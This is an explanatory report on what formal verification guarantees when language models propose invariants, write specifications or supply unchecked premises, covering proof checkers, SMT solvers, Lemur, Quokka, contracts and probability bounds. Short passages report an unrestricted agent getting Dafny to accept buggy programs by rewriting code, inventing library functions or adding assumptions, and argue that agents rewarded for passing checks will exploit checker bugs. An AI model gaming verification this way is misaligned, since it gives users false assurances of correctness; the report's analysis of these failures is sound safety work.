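# What formal verification guarantees when a language model supplies its premises

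## What a formal tool proves and where a language model enters

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program, a circuit or a mathematical argument has a precisely stated property. A proof covers every input to a program, while a test tries only a handful. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing and Tony Hoare, and notes that large verified systems have stayed rare because they take experts years to build. Language models are changing that because they write proofs with little expert effort, but they also write many of the statements that the proofs start from. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, such code is an important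 signal, but if an AI wrote it, the reader has to run some tests before relying on it.

### Proof assistants and SMT solvers

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of logic. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now renamed Rocq). The mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists examples that include the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

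Proofs at that level of detail are far too long to write by hand, so users rely on tactics, which are small programs that generate the steps. A tactic can be complicated and buggy without doing harm, because everything it generates goes to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof step. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's checker, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Under this criterion, someone deciding whether to believe a proof can ignore how it was found and look only at the checker that runs on it. A language model can therefore take the place of a tactic, since the kernel checks the steps it generates in the same way.

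An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") does a different job. It takes logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects, and decides whether any choice of values makes all of them true together. This also gives a way to test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P₁, …, Pₖ. The user hands the solver the premises along with the *negation* of C. If no values satisfy

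P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₖ ∧ ¬C

then there is no situation in which the premises hold and C fails, so C follows. Suppose the premises are "every order above 100 euros ships free" and "this order comes to 120 euros". Adding "this order does not ship free" makes the set contradictory, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and free shipping follows. Program verifiers use solvers in this way behind the scenes. Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, translates a program and the claims about it into a series of such queries, and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, as Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains.

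Suppose the shop charges for shipping on every order. The solver's result stays the same, because free shipping still follows from the two premises even though one of them is false. Proof assistants have the same limit. According to the Lean manual, a blue double check mark beside a theorem in Lean's editor means that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared in the file and its imports. Both kinds of tool therefore establish that the conclusion follows from the premises, without establishing that the premises are true.

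A tool is sound if it never accepts a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Soundness concerns only the inference, so a sound tool can still reach a false conclusion from a false premise. Real tools are sometimes unsound. Lean's kernel, for example, was the subject of two public postmortems in August 2026.

### Axioms, specifications and the trusted base

An axiom is a premise that the tool accepts without proof. Lean comes with three standard mathematical axioms, which logicians know to be consistent, and users can add more. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns that the system cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and that a single false one is enough to prove any statement. Lean does track which axioms each proof depends on, and a reader can print the list.

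People often add axioms because part of a system lies outside the proof assistant. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, calls some functions written in an ordinary programming language and uses axioms to declare that those functions exist. An engineer could go further and add axioms about what the functions return. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, object that this "circumvents the idea of verified software". They found no such axiom in CompCert's source code. People now have language models write statements of this kind about how outside code behaves.

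A specification is the formal statement of what a program or system should do. The tool proves that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what people wanted. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves", and that formal statements are hard to read.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verified result to hold: the checker, the compiler, the axioms, and the specification. For example, seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) with a proof that covers its C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of startup code, hardware that works as the model predicts, and devices that do not bypass the processor to overwrite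 memory. It also lists the consistency of the underlying logic and the correctness of the proof check, but advises readers worried about the proof to worry about the earlier items, which are "much more likely to cause problems".

That advice fits a project whose engineers don't want to fool their own prover, but Philipp argues that an AI agent rewarded for passing the check has every reason to find the checker's bugs. Philipp's project found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" verdict by plugging in values the solver supplies, but an "unsatisfiable" verdict comes with no such evidence. Philipp's remedy makes the solver produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small verified checker goes through. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages passed this check. This removes the solver from the trusted base but leaves the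 specification, which enters through human review and which Philipp concedes may be wrong.

### A loop

The following program is small enough to keep in one's head, and later sections return to it. The number n is an input.

```
x := 0
y := 0
while x < n:
    x := x + 1
    y := y + 2
```

The specification is that y = 2x when the program ends.

This is obviously true, but a verifier needs help to prove it. A loop may run any number of times, as *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) notes, so a proof cannot go through the passes one at a time. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. *Loop invariants* (2012) credits this approach to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. Here the invariant is that y is twice x. Each time the program reaches the start of the loop, the pair (x, y) is (0, 0), then (1, 2), then (2, 4), and so on. The condition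 can fail elsewhere in the loop. Halfway through the first pass, x has been raised but y has not, so the pair is (1, 0).

In this example the invariant happens to be the same formula as the specification. Usually the two differ, and somebody has to come up with the invariant.

The specification is also weaker than it may look, because a program that sets x and y to 0 and stops would meet it too. If the author wanted y to be twice the *input*, the right specification was y = 2n, and no proof of y = 2x will reveal that.

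### Three roles for a model

Computer scientists call a component an oracle when their argument doesn't depend on how the component works. Monniaux and Boulmé use the term for parts of the CompCert compiler such as the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers. The compiler does not assume that the allocator's results are correct. Autexier, in *On using large language models pre-trained on digital twins as oracles*, applies the term to language models. Here, the oracle is a language model whose answers a formal tool uses with no information about how the model reached them. The term doesn't specify whether anything checks the answers. That depends on which of three jobs the model is doing.

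A model can propose something that the tool then checks, such as an invariant or a proof. *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, which is about training small models to write invariants, has a loop in which x starts at 0 and y at 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. A useful invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. Finding it takes some insight because the equation appears nowhere in the code, but checking it takes a line of algebra, and a wrong guess wastes only time. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, call this pattern generate-and-check and say it is appealing because the correctness argument doesn't depend on the model. The pattern also works at scale. Lean now ships with a kernel named con-leche, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude that it is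 correct. The proof still assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and the compiler that builds con-leche could have bugs, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

A model can also translate natural language into formal statements, which is called autoformalization. In Lahiri's experiments, the documentation for one Python function loosely describes its input as groups of nested parentheses separated by spaces. The model formalized this as a condition that the string is not empty and has no leading, trailing or doubled spaces. This was a reasonable reading of the English, but it excluded exactly the inputs on which the function was buggy, so the verifier proved the buggy function correct. The proof was valid, but only for a narrower set of inputs than the function accepts. Autexier observes that a formalized requirement lacks the safety net that a proposed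 proof has, and that researchers still have to develop ways of checking it.

Mathematics has the same difficulty. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves its formal theorem. If that theorem is faithful, meaning that it matches the English statement, the mathematical result stands, but the written argument remains unchecked.

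Finally, a model can supply claims that nothing in the pipeline proves, about how a library behaves or what some domain is like. Another of Lahiri's programs was meant to return the largest element of a list, and the specification compared its result with Python's built-in `max`. The verifier had no definition of `max`, so the model had to write one. The program had a bug that added 1 to the answer. The model copied the program's loop, including the bug, into its definition of `max`, so the program's wrong answer matched the specification.

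A better library model would have prevented that mistake, but some questions like this have no formal answer to check against. Mitchell and Wang give the invented example of a payment handler that calls two outside components, one to parse a request and one to verify its signature, with no source code available for either. Whether the handler is safe depends on documentation, current security advisories and which fields the signature covers. A language model can read all of that and form a judgment, but a kernel cannot check that judgment.

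For each role, the rest of this report describes which part of the guarantee is independent of the model and which part becomes conditional (it holds if certain premises are true) or statistical (it holds in a measured share of cases).

The roles often occur together. Another Python function from Lahiri adds 1 to each number in a list and returns the average, and the claim is that the result equals the original list's average plus 1. The model rewrites the function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It translates the remark that the list "must be non-empty" into a formal condition on the length, and it defines Python's `sum` from two sentences of documentation. Then it proposes two lemmas, including one that adding 1 to every element raises the sum by the length of the list. Dafny checks the lemmas and proves the claim. But it has no access to Python, so it cannot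 check that the real `sum` matches the definition. The claim also requires the list to contain exact fractions, because ordinary computer division rounds.

Lahiri therefore measures accuracy rather than promising end-to-end soundness. The test set had 206 Python programs, half of them buggy. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the pipeline gave a verdict on 128, each with a machine-checked proof, and 118 of those verdicts (92%) agreed with the labels. That pipeline fixes the translation and the library definitions before the proof search begins. When Lahiri dropped such restrictions and let an agent work until Dafny accepted something, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Dafny made no checking error in the false proofs, but in most of them the agent had rewritten the code, and in the rest it had restated the goal using library functions it invented or had added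 an outright assumption.

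## Theory: guesses that the tool checks before using

When a model guesses a loop invariant, the verifier checks three conditions before relying on it. Write P for what holds before the loop, B for the loop's condition, S for its body, Q for the specification and I for the guessed invariant. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, call the conditions initiation, preservation and exit:

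P ⇒ I

{I ∧ B} S {I}

I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q

The arrow means "implies". The middle line means that if I and B hold and the body runs once, I holds afterwards. The proof is by induction. Initiation establishes the invariant before the first pass, preservation carries it from each pass to the next, and the exit condition ensures that it is strong enough to imply the specification.

### Three guesses for one loop

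The loop from the previous section starts x and y at 0 and, while x < n, adds 1 to x and 2 to y. The specification is y = 2x.

Suppose a model guesses y = 2x. At the start both sides are 0, so initiation holds. If y = 2x before the body runs, then running it once gives x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y + 2, so y′ = 2x + 2 = 2x′ and preservation holds. The exit condition is trivial because the guess is the same formula as the specification. All three conditions hold, so the verifier accepts the guess.

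Now suppose the guess is x < n. This is a natural mistake, since x < n holds whenever the body begins. King and Koutavas deliberately create such mistakes to train small models, and one of their 26 ways to corrupt a correct invariant is to add the loop's condition to it. The guess fails initiation when n is 0. It also fails preservation when x = n − 1, because the body then raises x to n. But it passes the exit condition. When the loop ends, x ≥ n, which contradicts x < n, and a contradiction implies everything, including y = 2x. A tool that skipped initiation and preservation would therefore accept x < n as a proof of any specification.

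The guess x ≥ 0 has the opposite problem. It holds at the start, and adding 1 preserves it, but it fails the exit condition because it is too weak to imply y = 2x. The values x = 5, y = 0 and n = 5 satisfy both x ≥ 0 and x ≥ n, but y is not 2x. The program never reaches those values, but the guess doesn't rule them out.

A true guess can also fail preservation, so a rejection doesn't show that the guess is false. The guess that y is never 3 is true of this loop, but the check covers every state that satisfies the guess, including states with y = 1, and the body changes y from 1 to 3.

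An accepted invariant proves only partial correctness, meaning that the specification holds *if* the program terminates. Without the two lines in the loop's body, y = 2x would still pass all three conditions, but the program would run forever for positive n. Dafny, which King and Koutavas use, also requires a proof of termination by default. For the original loop, that proof would use the fact that n − x shrinks on every pass.

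Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) that no algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every program and specification, so someone or something has to guess. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes generate-and-check in terms of probability. If a claim is true, the model finds a proof with some probability p, which is higher for better models. If the claim is false, the proof checker rejects whatever the model writes, so the probability of an accepted proof is 0 even with a poor model.

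### Lemur: assume first, prove later

A proof often needs several guesses that support one another, which makes it harder to be sure that the result doesn't depend on an unproved guess. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) set out rules for this case in *Lemur* and proved them sound.

Lemur works with properties, which are conditions attached to lines of the program. The model can propose properties that might help prove the current goal and repair proposals that failed. It cannot change the program or mark anything as proved. An ordinary verifier checks whether a property is true and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

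To assume a property q, Lemur modifies the program so that a run stops if it reaches q's line while q is false. The verifier then checks whether the goal holds on all the remaining runs. If it does, q implies the goal. Lemur must still determine whether q is true in the original program.

Lemur keeps a list of goals, which begins with the property the user wants to prove, and at most one assumption at a time. It has eight rules:

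| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier answers "unknown" on the current goal | A proposal from the model becomes the assumption |
| Repair 1 | The answer is still "unknown" under the assumption | A repaired version replaces the assumption |
| Decide | The verifier proves the goal under the assumption | The assumption becomes the next goal, and no assumption remains |
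| Repair 2 | The verifier refutes a goal that came from the model | Lemur drops that goal and assumes a repaired version |
| Backtrack | The verifier cannot prove a goal that came from the model | Lemur drops that goal and assumes a new proposal |
| Success 1 | The verifier proves the current goal with no assumption | The original property holds |
| Success 2 | The previous goal also follows from the negation of the current one, which is "stable" | The original property holds |
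| Fail | The verifier refutes the original property | The original property is false |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a loop that starts x at 0 and adds 4 on every pass. The claim to prove is that x is never 30. The claim fails preservation on its own, because x = 26 satisfies it and the next pass makes x 30. In a 2023 competition, 19 of the 24 tools failed to solve a version of this small task.

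Suppose the model proposes that x is even. This is true, but 30 is also even, so the verifier still returns "unknown". The model then changes the proposal to "x is a multiple of 4". Under that assumption x cannot be 30, so Decide makes the assumption the next goal. The assumption holds at the start and adding 4 preserves it, so the verifier proves it without any assumption. Success 1 then applies.

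The model might instead propose "x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4". This is false at the start, when x is 0. But 30 leaves remainder 2, so the false property still implies the claim, and Decide applies. The proof is safe only because Decide makes the property a goal to be proved instead of assuming it. The verifier cannot prove it on the original program, so Lemur backtracks. A pipeline without this step would report a proof that rests on an unproven assumption. The next section discusses this situation.

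The theorem is that if Lemur reaches success through any sequence of valid rule applications, the original property holds on every run of the program. The proof first shows that every goal on the list implies the original property. This is trivial at the start, when the original property is the only goal. Only Decide lengthens the list, and it requires a proof from the verifier that the new goal implies the one before it. Success 1 requires a proof of the last goal with no assumption, so the original property follows. The proof for Success 2 ends slightly differently. The argument uses no fact about the model, so it holds even if the model guesses at random or tries to deceive.

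Wu and colleagues also prove that if Lemur reaches "fail", the property is false. This holds even when an assumption is unproved. Assumptions only remove runs, so any run that violates the property under an assumption is also a run of the original program.

Success 2 even uses guesses that may be false. A property is stable if, within any run, it is always true or always false at its line. In the loop with x and y, "n is positive" is stable because the program never changes n. If a goal follows from a stable guess and also from its negation, the goal holds whether or not the guess is true.

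Lemur's rules do not guarantee an answer. The model may keep making useless proposals for one goal, or it may make an endless series of false proposals, each implying the one before. Wu and colleagues therefore cap the number of proposals per goal and require each new property to be on an earlier line than the goal it supports. With these limits, the procedure always stops, but it sometimes returns "unknown".

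The choice of model affects how often the tool finds a proof. In 2023 Lemur solved 107 of 133 standard problems with GPT-4 and 103 with GPT-3.5, while the verifier ESBMC alone solved 68. On 47 harder programs, Lemur solved 25 with GPT-4 and 14 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 needed 90 proposals for one of the standard problems. Lemur found fewer proofs with GPT-3.5, but each came with the same guarantee.

### Quokka: two queries

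*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the model make one guess q at the start of a loop, without the list of goals, the repairs or the backtracking. The system then sends the verifier two queries in parallel, the first to check whether q holds on the original program and the second to check whether the target property holds assuming q. If both answers are "true", the target holds, because an assumption that is true on every run removes no runs. If the second answer is "false", the target is false whether or not q holds. Any other combination is inconclusive.

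This proof treats a guess as a formula, but in practice a guess is C code. In C, `x == 7` compares x with 7, while `x = 7` sets x to 7, so a guess written with `=` by mistake could change the program under test. Before guesses reach the verifier, Quokka rejects any that contain assignments or increments.

The baseline verifier, UAutomizer, can find invariants by itself, so Wei and colleagues measured how much a model speeds it up. They used 866 programs from a verification competition and counted the model's running time, about one second per guess for GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2's guesses, UAutomizer solved 21 programs within 60 seconds that it could not solve alone in that time, but only one such program within 500 seconds. With the best of eight guesses, it solved 41 extra programs at 30 seconds, 25 at 60 and 3 at 500.

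Part of the decline comes from the test set. Wei and colleagues concentrated on programs that UAutomizer can solve within the time budget, which leaves little to gain at 500 seconds. They take the decline as a sign that models struggle with the hardest programs, but Lemur's set of 47 programs, none of which UAutomizer solved in ten minutes, is a fairer test of hard cases. Quokka solved 24 of the 47 within 500 seconds, and Lemur, rerun with the same GPT-5.2, solved 20.

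Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time, and found that only 7 of the guesses were incorrect. In 19 cases the model had repeated the target property, which left the verifier with its original problem, and 4 more guesses were nearly the same as the target. Another 9 were true but trivial, and 5 were strong invariants that the verifier still could not use in time. In the other 6 cases the target itself was false. In one program, two counters start at 0 and go up by 1 together. The model guessed that they are always equal, which can be proved in one line, but the verifier still ran out of time. The user gets the same "unknown" whether the guess was bad or the verifier was too weak. Pirzada and colleagues describe their own similar system as "always sound but incomplete".

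### How well models guess in 2026

Models have largely solved the older test sets. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct invariants for all 110 of its Dafny programs. It also cites a system that combines reasoning models with SMT solvers and solves all 133 problems in a standard set, of which Lemur solved 107.

In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) solved 445 of 460 C programs with GPT-4.1, counting a program as solved if at least one of five runs succeeded. When a guessed invariant fails, their system prompts the model to write out why it ought to work. A separate session of the model translates each step of the explanation into a formula, and an SMT solver checks whether the step follows. In one program, a counter j goes up by 1 until j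 > m. One step in the model's explanation was that j must then be m + 1, which is true of the program but does not follow from the guessed invariant. After feedback on that step, the model added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1. A bad translation cannot cause the system to accept a wrong invariant, because it affects only the next guess, and a verifier still checks the final invariant against the program.

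Models that run on a single local machine do nearly as well. In the tests by Pirzada and colleagues, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters solved 431 of 499 problems. The system can solve 75 of the problems without calling a model, by first trying simple comparisons between pairs of variables. Much smaller models need special training. King and Koutavas tested two on 472 Dafny programs, with no examples in the prompt. Training on correct and corrupted invariants raised a small Gemma model's score from 8.1% to 50.8%, and a small Qwen model's from 9.3% to 53.6%.

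The pattern also works for finding bugs. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of a loop that violates its specification only after 1,000 passes. The model proposes a summary of 500 passes, such as "i goes up by 500 and x by 1,000", instead of listing each pass, and adds a formula for the states in between. A solver certifies short summaries first and uses them to certify longer ones. Two summaries of 500 passes then reach the violation. Jiang's system settled 228 of 260 problems that a leading solver had failed to settle in 30 minutes, 42 of them by proving that the specification can fail.

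Most of the programs in this research are short. Programs in Quokka's test set average 52 lines, and those in four earlier sets average between 18 and 25. High scores on them are weak evidence of performance on large systems, where the verifier may run out of time no matter how good the guesses are.

### The 4/δ bound

Since bad guesses cost time, an engineer would like to know how much time to allow. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula. They model a pipeline with four stages: write the code, compile it, find an invariant and run the solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the pipeline tries the same stage again. The probability that the first success comes on attempt k is

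(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻¹ δ

and the mean number of attempts is 1/δ. Four stages therefore take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 if δ is 0.5 and 40 if δ is 0.1. Under these assumptions 4/δ is the exact mean and not just a bound. (Dantas and colleagues also give the exact mean as 4/δ − 3, but this can't be right, since a perfect model with δ = 1 would then clear four stages in one attempt.)

They report that more than 90,000 trials matched the formula. The trials involved no language model or verifier. A program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them in groups of four. The results were therefore bound to match the formula, and they support its arithmetic but not the theorem's assumptions.

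One assumption is that δ is the same on every attempt. The values that Dantas and colleagues take from other research, between 0.36 and 0.88, are mostly success rates over whole test sets, which mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. The average rate of 0.5 predicts 2 attempts per stage, but the real mean is (1/0.9 + 1/0.1)/2, or about 5.6. Using an average δ never overestimates the expected number of attempts, because the average of 1/δ is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of δ. The formula therefore gives a minimum for that number, while an engineer setting a time limit needs a maximum.

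The gap can be much larger. For a single problem with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that the average over many problems can fall far more slowly, as a power of k, if enough of them have p close to zero. They found this pattern in older models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts. A fixed δ of 0.5 would leave practically none. With the even spread, the mean number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite.

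The invariant results of Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. With GPT-4.1, 93.1% of individual runs succeeded. If every program had that chance of success, the probability that all five runs on a program would fail would be 0.069⁵, or less than two in a million, and all 460 programs would almost certainly have been solved at least once. But 15 were never solved, and they account for 75 of the roughly 159 failed runs.

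The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. That may fit a pipeline that repeats the same prompt, but many pipelines add the failed attempt and the error message to the next prompt. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared the two approaches in formal theorem proving. DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write proofs, solved 34 of 137 problems with a fresh retry, but only 12 when the prompt contained the failed attempt and the correct error message. A Qwen model solved 45 of 167 with a fresh retry and 40 with the added feedback. In a longer experiment on 11 problems, filling the prompt with earlier failures lowered Qwen's success rate by 40 percentage points compared with fresh retries, though with so few problems the true effect could be anywhere from 17 to 62 points. Feedback can also help, as it did with the missing bound on j. In both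 cases the chance of success depends on the earlier attempts, so a constant δ doesn't describe it.

Finally, the modelled pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. If the model writes a buggy program that compiles, no invariant can prove it correct, so the chance of success drops to 0 and the pipeline retries forever. A real system needs a way to return to the code and a limit on attempts, like Lemur's. A bad estimate of δ can waste computing time or make a system give up too early, but it cannot make the verifier accept a false claim.

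### What the theorem takes as given

Lemur's theorem starts from a sound verifier, a program and a property, and its guarantee is only as good as those three.

Wu and colleagues assume that the verifier is sound. In practice they use existing, widely tested verifiers, but a bug in one could still cause it to accept a false guess.

The program must also stay unchanged. None of Lemur's rules changes it, whereas Lahiri's unrestricted agents got Dafny to accept buggy programs mostly by rewriting them. Even when the program is unchanged, the verifier checks a mathematical model of it, which may leave things out. The proof of y = 2x above treats x and y as integers of unlimited size. In C, with 32-bit signed integers, y exceeds its maximum value when x reaches 2³⁰, about a billion, and the language does not define what happens next. A verifier that models machine arithmetic would reject the proof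 unless the specification limited n. Pirzada and colleagues excluded 21 of their 520 test problems because this kind of overflow was unavoidable.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that classical verification theory treats the specification, the property to be proved, as given from outside and trusted. That assumption no longer holds when a model writes the specification. The paper describes a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but still went wrong in use, because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. The same can happen in Lean when a model formalizes its own reasoning one step at a time. Lean's kernel checks the proof of each step, but the model writes the statements and chooses which cases they cover.

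## Theory: results that depend on unchecked premises

Lemur cannot report success until the verifier has proved every property that the argument relies on. Many pipelines have no such step, because nothing in them could prove the premise. Engineers who assemble cars and aircraft from other companies' parts have long had the same difficulty and handle it with assume-guarantee contracts.

### The assume-guarantee rule

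An assume-guarantee contract is a pair of statements, A and G. The assumption A is what a component needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee G is what it delivers if it gets it. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define this in terms of runs, where a run is a complete history of the system's variables. A component M satisfies the contract if

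M ∩ A ⊆ G

G holds on every run of M where A holds. On other runs, M may do anything.

Two steps then lead to an unconditional result:

1. M delivers G if A holds.
2. The environment delivers A.
3. Therefore G holds.

The first two lines need different evidence because line 1 is about the component and line 2 is about everything around it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separately defines a valid implementation, which satisfies line 1, and a valid environment, which satisfies line 2.

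Mitchell and Wang imagine a payment handler that calls an outside component to verify signatures. Let G be the claim "the handler never pays on a forged request" and A the claim "the signature component rejects every forged request". A verifier can prove "if A, then G" from the handler's code by showing that the handler pays only after the signature component has approved the request. Nobody has the component's source code, so the verifier can't prove A in the same way. If a language model reads the documentation and reports that A holds, A is still unproved. The pipeline has proved only "if A, then G", and a tool that prints "verified: G" omits the condition that A holds.

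The conditional is still useful because an engineer can see from it which statement to investigate, and it is true no matter who wrote A. But it becomes easier to prove as A becomes stronger. At the extreme, if no run satisfies A, then M ∩ A is empty and every component satisfies the contract. Xiao and colleagues exclude that extreme by requiring that at least one environment could satisfy A, which still allows an assumption that is possible but false.

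In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for vehicles and robots that contain AI models. In their view, a contract documents what a learned component is expected to need and deliver, but is not a guarantee by itself. They would let models draft such contracts, but as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles".

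### Circular contracts

Line 2 does not follow automatically when the environment is another component with its own contract. Suppose one component sets a number x and another sets a number y. The first contract is "if y is 0, then x is 0" and the second is "if x is 0, then y is 0". Each component guarantees what the other assumes, but the two contracts together do not imply that both numbers are 0.

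Now suppose the first component copies y into x and the second copies x into y. Both satisfy their contracts, but x and y can also both be 1, with each component copying the other's 1. Together, the contracts establish only that x and y are both zero or both nonzero. Delahaye and Caillaud's composition rule gives exactly this weaker result because it rewrites each guarantee as "if A, then G" before combining them.

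The stronger conclusion needs a starting point, which usually comes from ordering the steps in time. Suppose that x and y both start at 0, and that each component's guarantee holds one step after its assumption does. Then both numbers are 0 at step 0, so they are also 0 at step 1, and so on by induction. The proof of a loop invariant has the same form, with initiation as its starting point.

A model that writes contracts for two functions in the same program can create such a circle. In the first function's contract it writes that the second function validates the input, and in the second's contract it writes that the first has already done so. Each function then passes its own verification even though neither validates the input.

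### Satisfiability modulo oracles

*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) defines what a solver's verdict means when some facts come from a component the solver cannot inspect. The oracles in the paper are ordinary programs, such as a test for prime numbers, but the definitions apply to anything that answers queries.

One of their examples asks for three primes whose product is 76. The solver treats "is prime" as an unknown function and looks for values that could work, such as 1, 1 and 76. The system then queries the oracle on whether 1 is prime and adds the answer, "no", to a list of assumptions A. The solver tries again with the longer list. When it proposes 2, 2 and 19, and the oracle returns "yes" for 2 and 19, the system returns "satisfiable" together with A. If no values fit both the problem and A, it returns "unsatisfiable", again with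 A. The problem took less than a second with this oracle, but the solver CVC4 did not solve it when the formula included the definition of a prime.

Write ρ for the problem, f for the unknown numbers and θ for the function that the oracle computes. The definitions are then:

- unsatisfiable: no choice of f and θ makes A ∧ ρ true
- satisfiable: some choice of f makes A ⇒ ρ true for *every* θ

By the correctness theorem, the system returns a verdict exactly when the problem has the corresponding status under these definitions. Both definitions contain A, so correctness here is relative to the oracle's answers.

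Suppose a language model acts as the oracle and answers that 19 is not prime. The only way to write 76 as a product of three primes is 2 × 2 × 19, so no solution is left. The verdict "unsatisfiable" is then correct under the definition but false as a statement about arithmetic. The theorem still holds, because "19 is not prime" is in A. A user who receives the list can find the mistake in it, but the verdict alone is not enough.

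The theorem also requires the oracle to always give the same answer to the same query and to return only values of θ. Without these restrictions, A can be inconsistent, which makes the problem both satisfiable and unsatisfiable, because A ⇒ ρ holds trivially and no values make A ∧ ρ true. A language model may well give different answers to the same query. The system keeps a single run consistent by looking up earlier answers before it sends a new query, but a second run could end with the opposite verdict.

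Polgreen and colleagues also use oracles to help write programs. They divide the oracles' answers into constraints, which guide the search for a candidate program, and assumptions, which are used in the final check of that candidate. A wrong constraint can waste time or end the search too early, but of the two, only a wrong assumption can get a bad program accepted.

### The sum bound

How likely is a wrong conclusion if each premise has some chance of being false? Suppose that C follows from premises P₁, …, Pₖ. If all the premises are true, C is true. So whenever C is false, at least one premise is false, and

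Pr(C is false) ≤ Pr(at least one Pᵢ is false) ≤ Pr(P₁ is false) + … + Pr(Pₖ is false)

The first inequality holds because the proof is valid. The second holds because the sum counts a case with several false premises more than once. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this result central to his probability logic. He called the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. In these terms, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion never exceeds the total uncertainty of its premises.

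With 20 premises, each false with probability 1%, the conclusion is false with probability at most 20%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false premise is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

The chance that at least one premise is false reaches 20% only if no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are always false together, because the model misread one clause on which all of them depend, the chance is 1%. The bound holds in both cases, so we don't need to know which applies. The conclusion can also be true by luck when a premise is false, so its chance of being false may be even lower.

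The sum grows with the number of premises but not with the length of the proof, because steps that a sound kernel has checked add nothing to it. If each of a hundred premises has a 1% chance of being false, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Premises that the proof never uses can be left out of the sum, and a later section describes how to find the ones it does use.

### Probabilistic contracts

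Contracts can also be probabilistic. In Delahaye and Caillaud's version, some of a component's inputs are random, and the contract states their distribution. A component satisfies the contract with level β if the guarantee holds with probability at least β over those inputs, whatever values the remaining inputs take. For example, a manufacturer could give a supplier the distribution and ask for a part that works on 90% of runs.

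If two parts satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the combined system has level β₁ × β₂. This requires that the two contracts share no random inputs, that neither part controls a random input of the other, and that the two sets of inputs are independent. Twenty such parts at 99% give 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, the complement of the 18.2% above. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability, and shows how to check such contracts by reducing the task to classical verification problems.

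Premises that one model has extracted from one document are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities is unjustified. The sum bound still applies. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool for verifying vehicles and drones with learned components, uses this bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If each of twenty contracts holds with probability at least 99%, all twenty hold with probability at least 80%.

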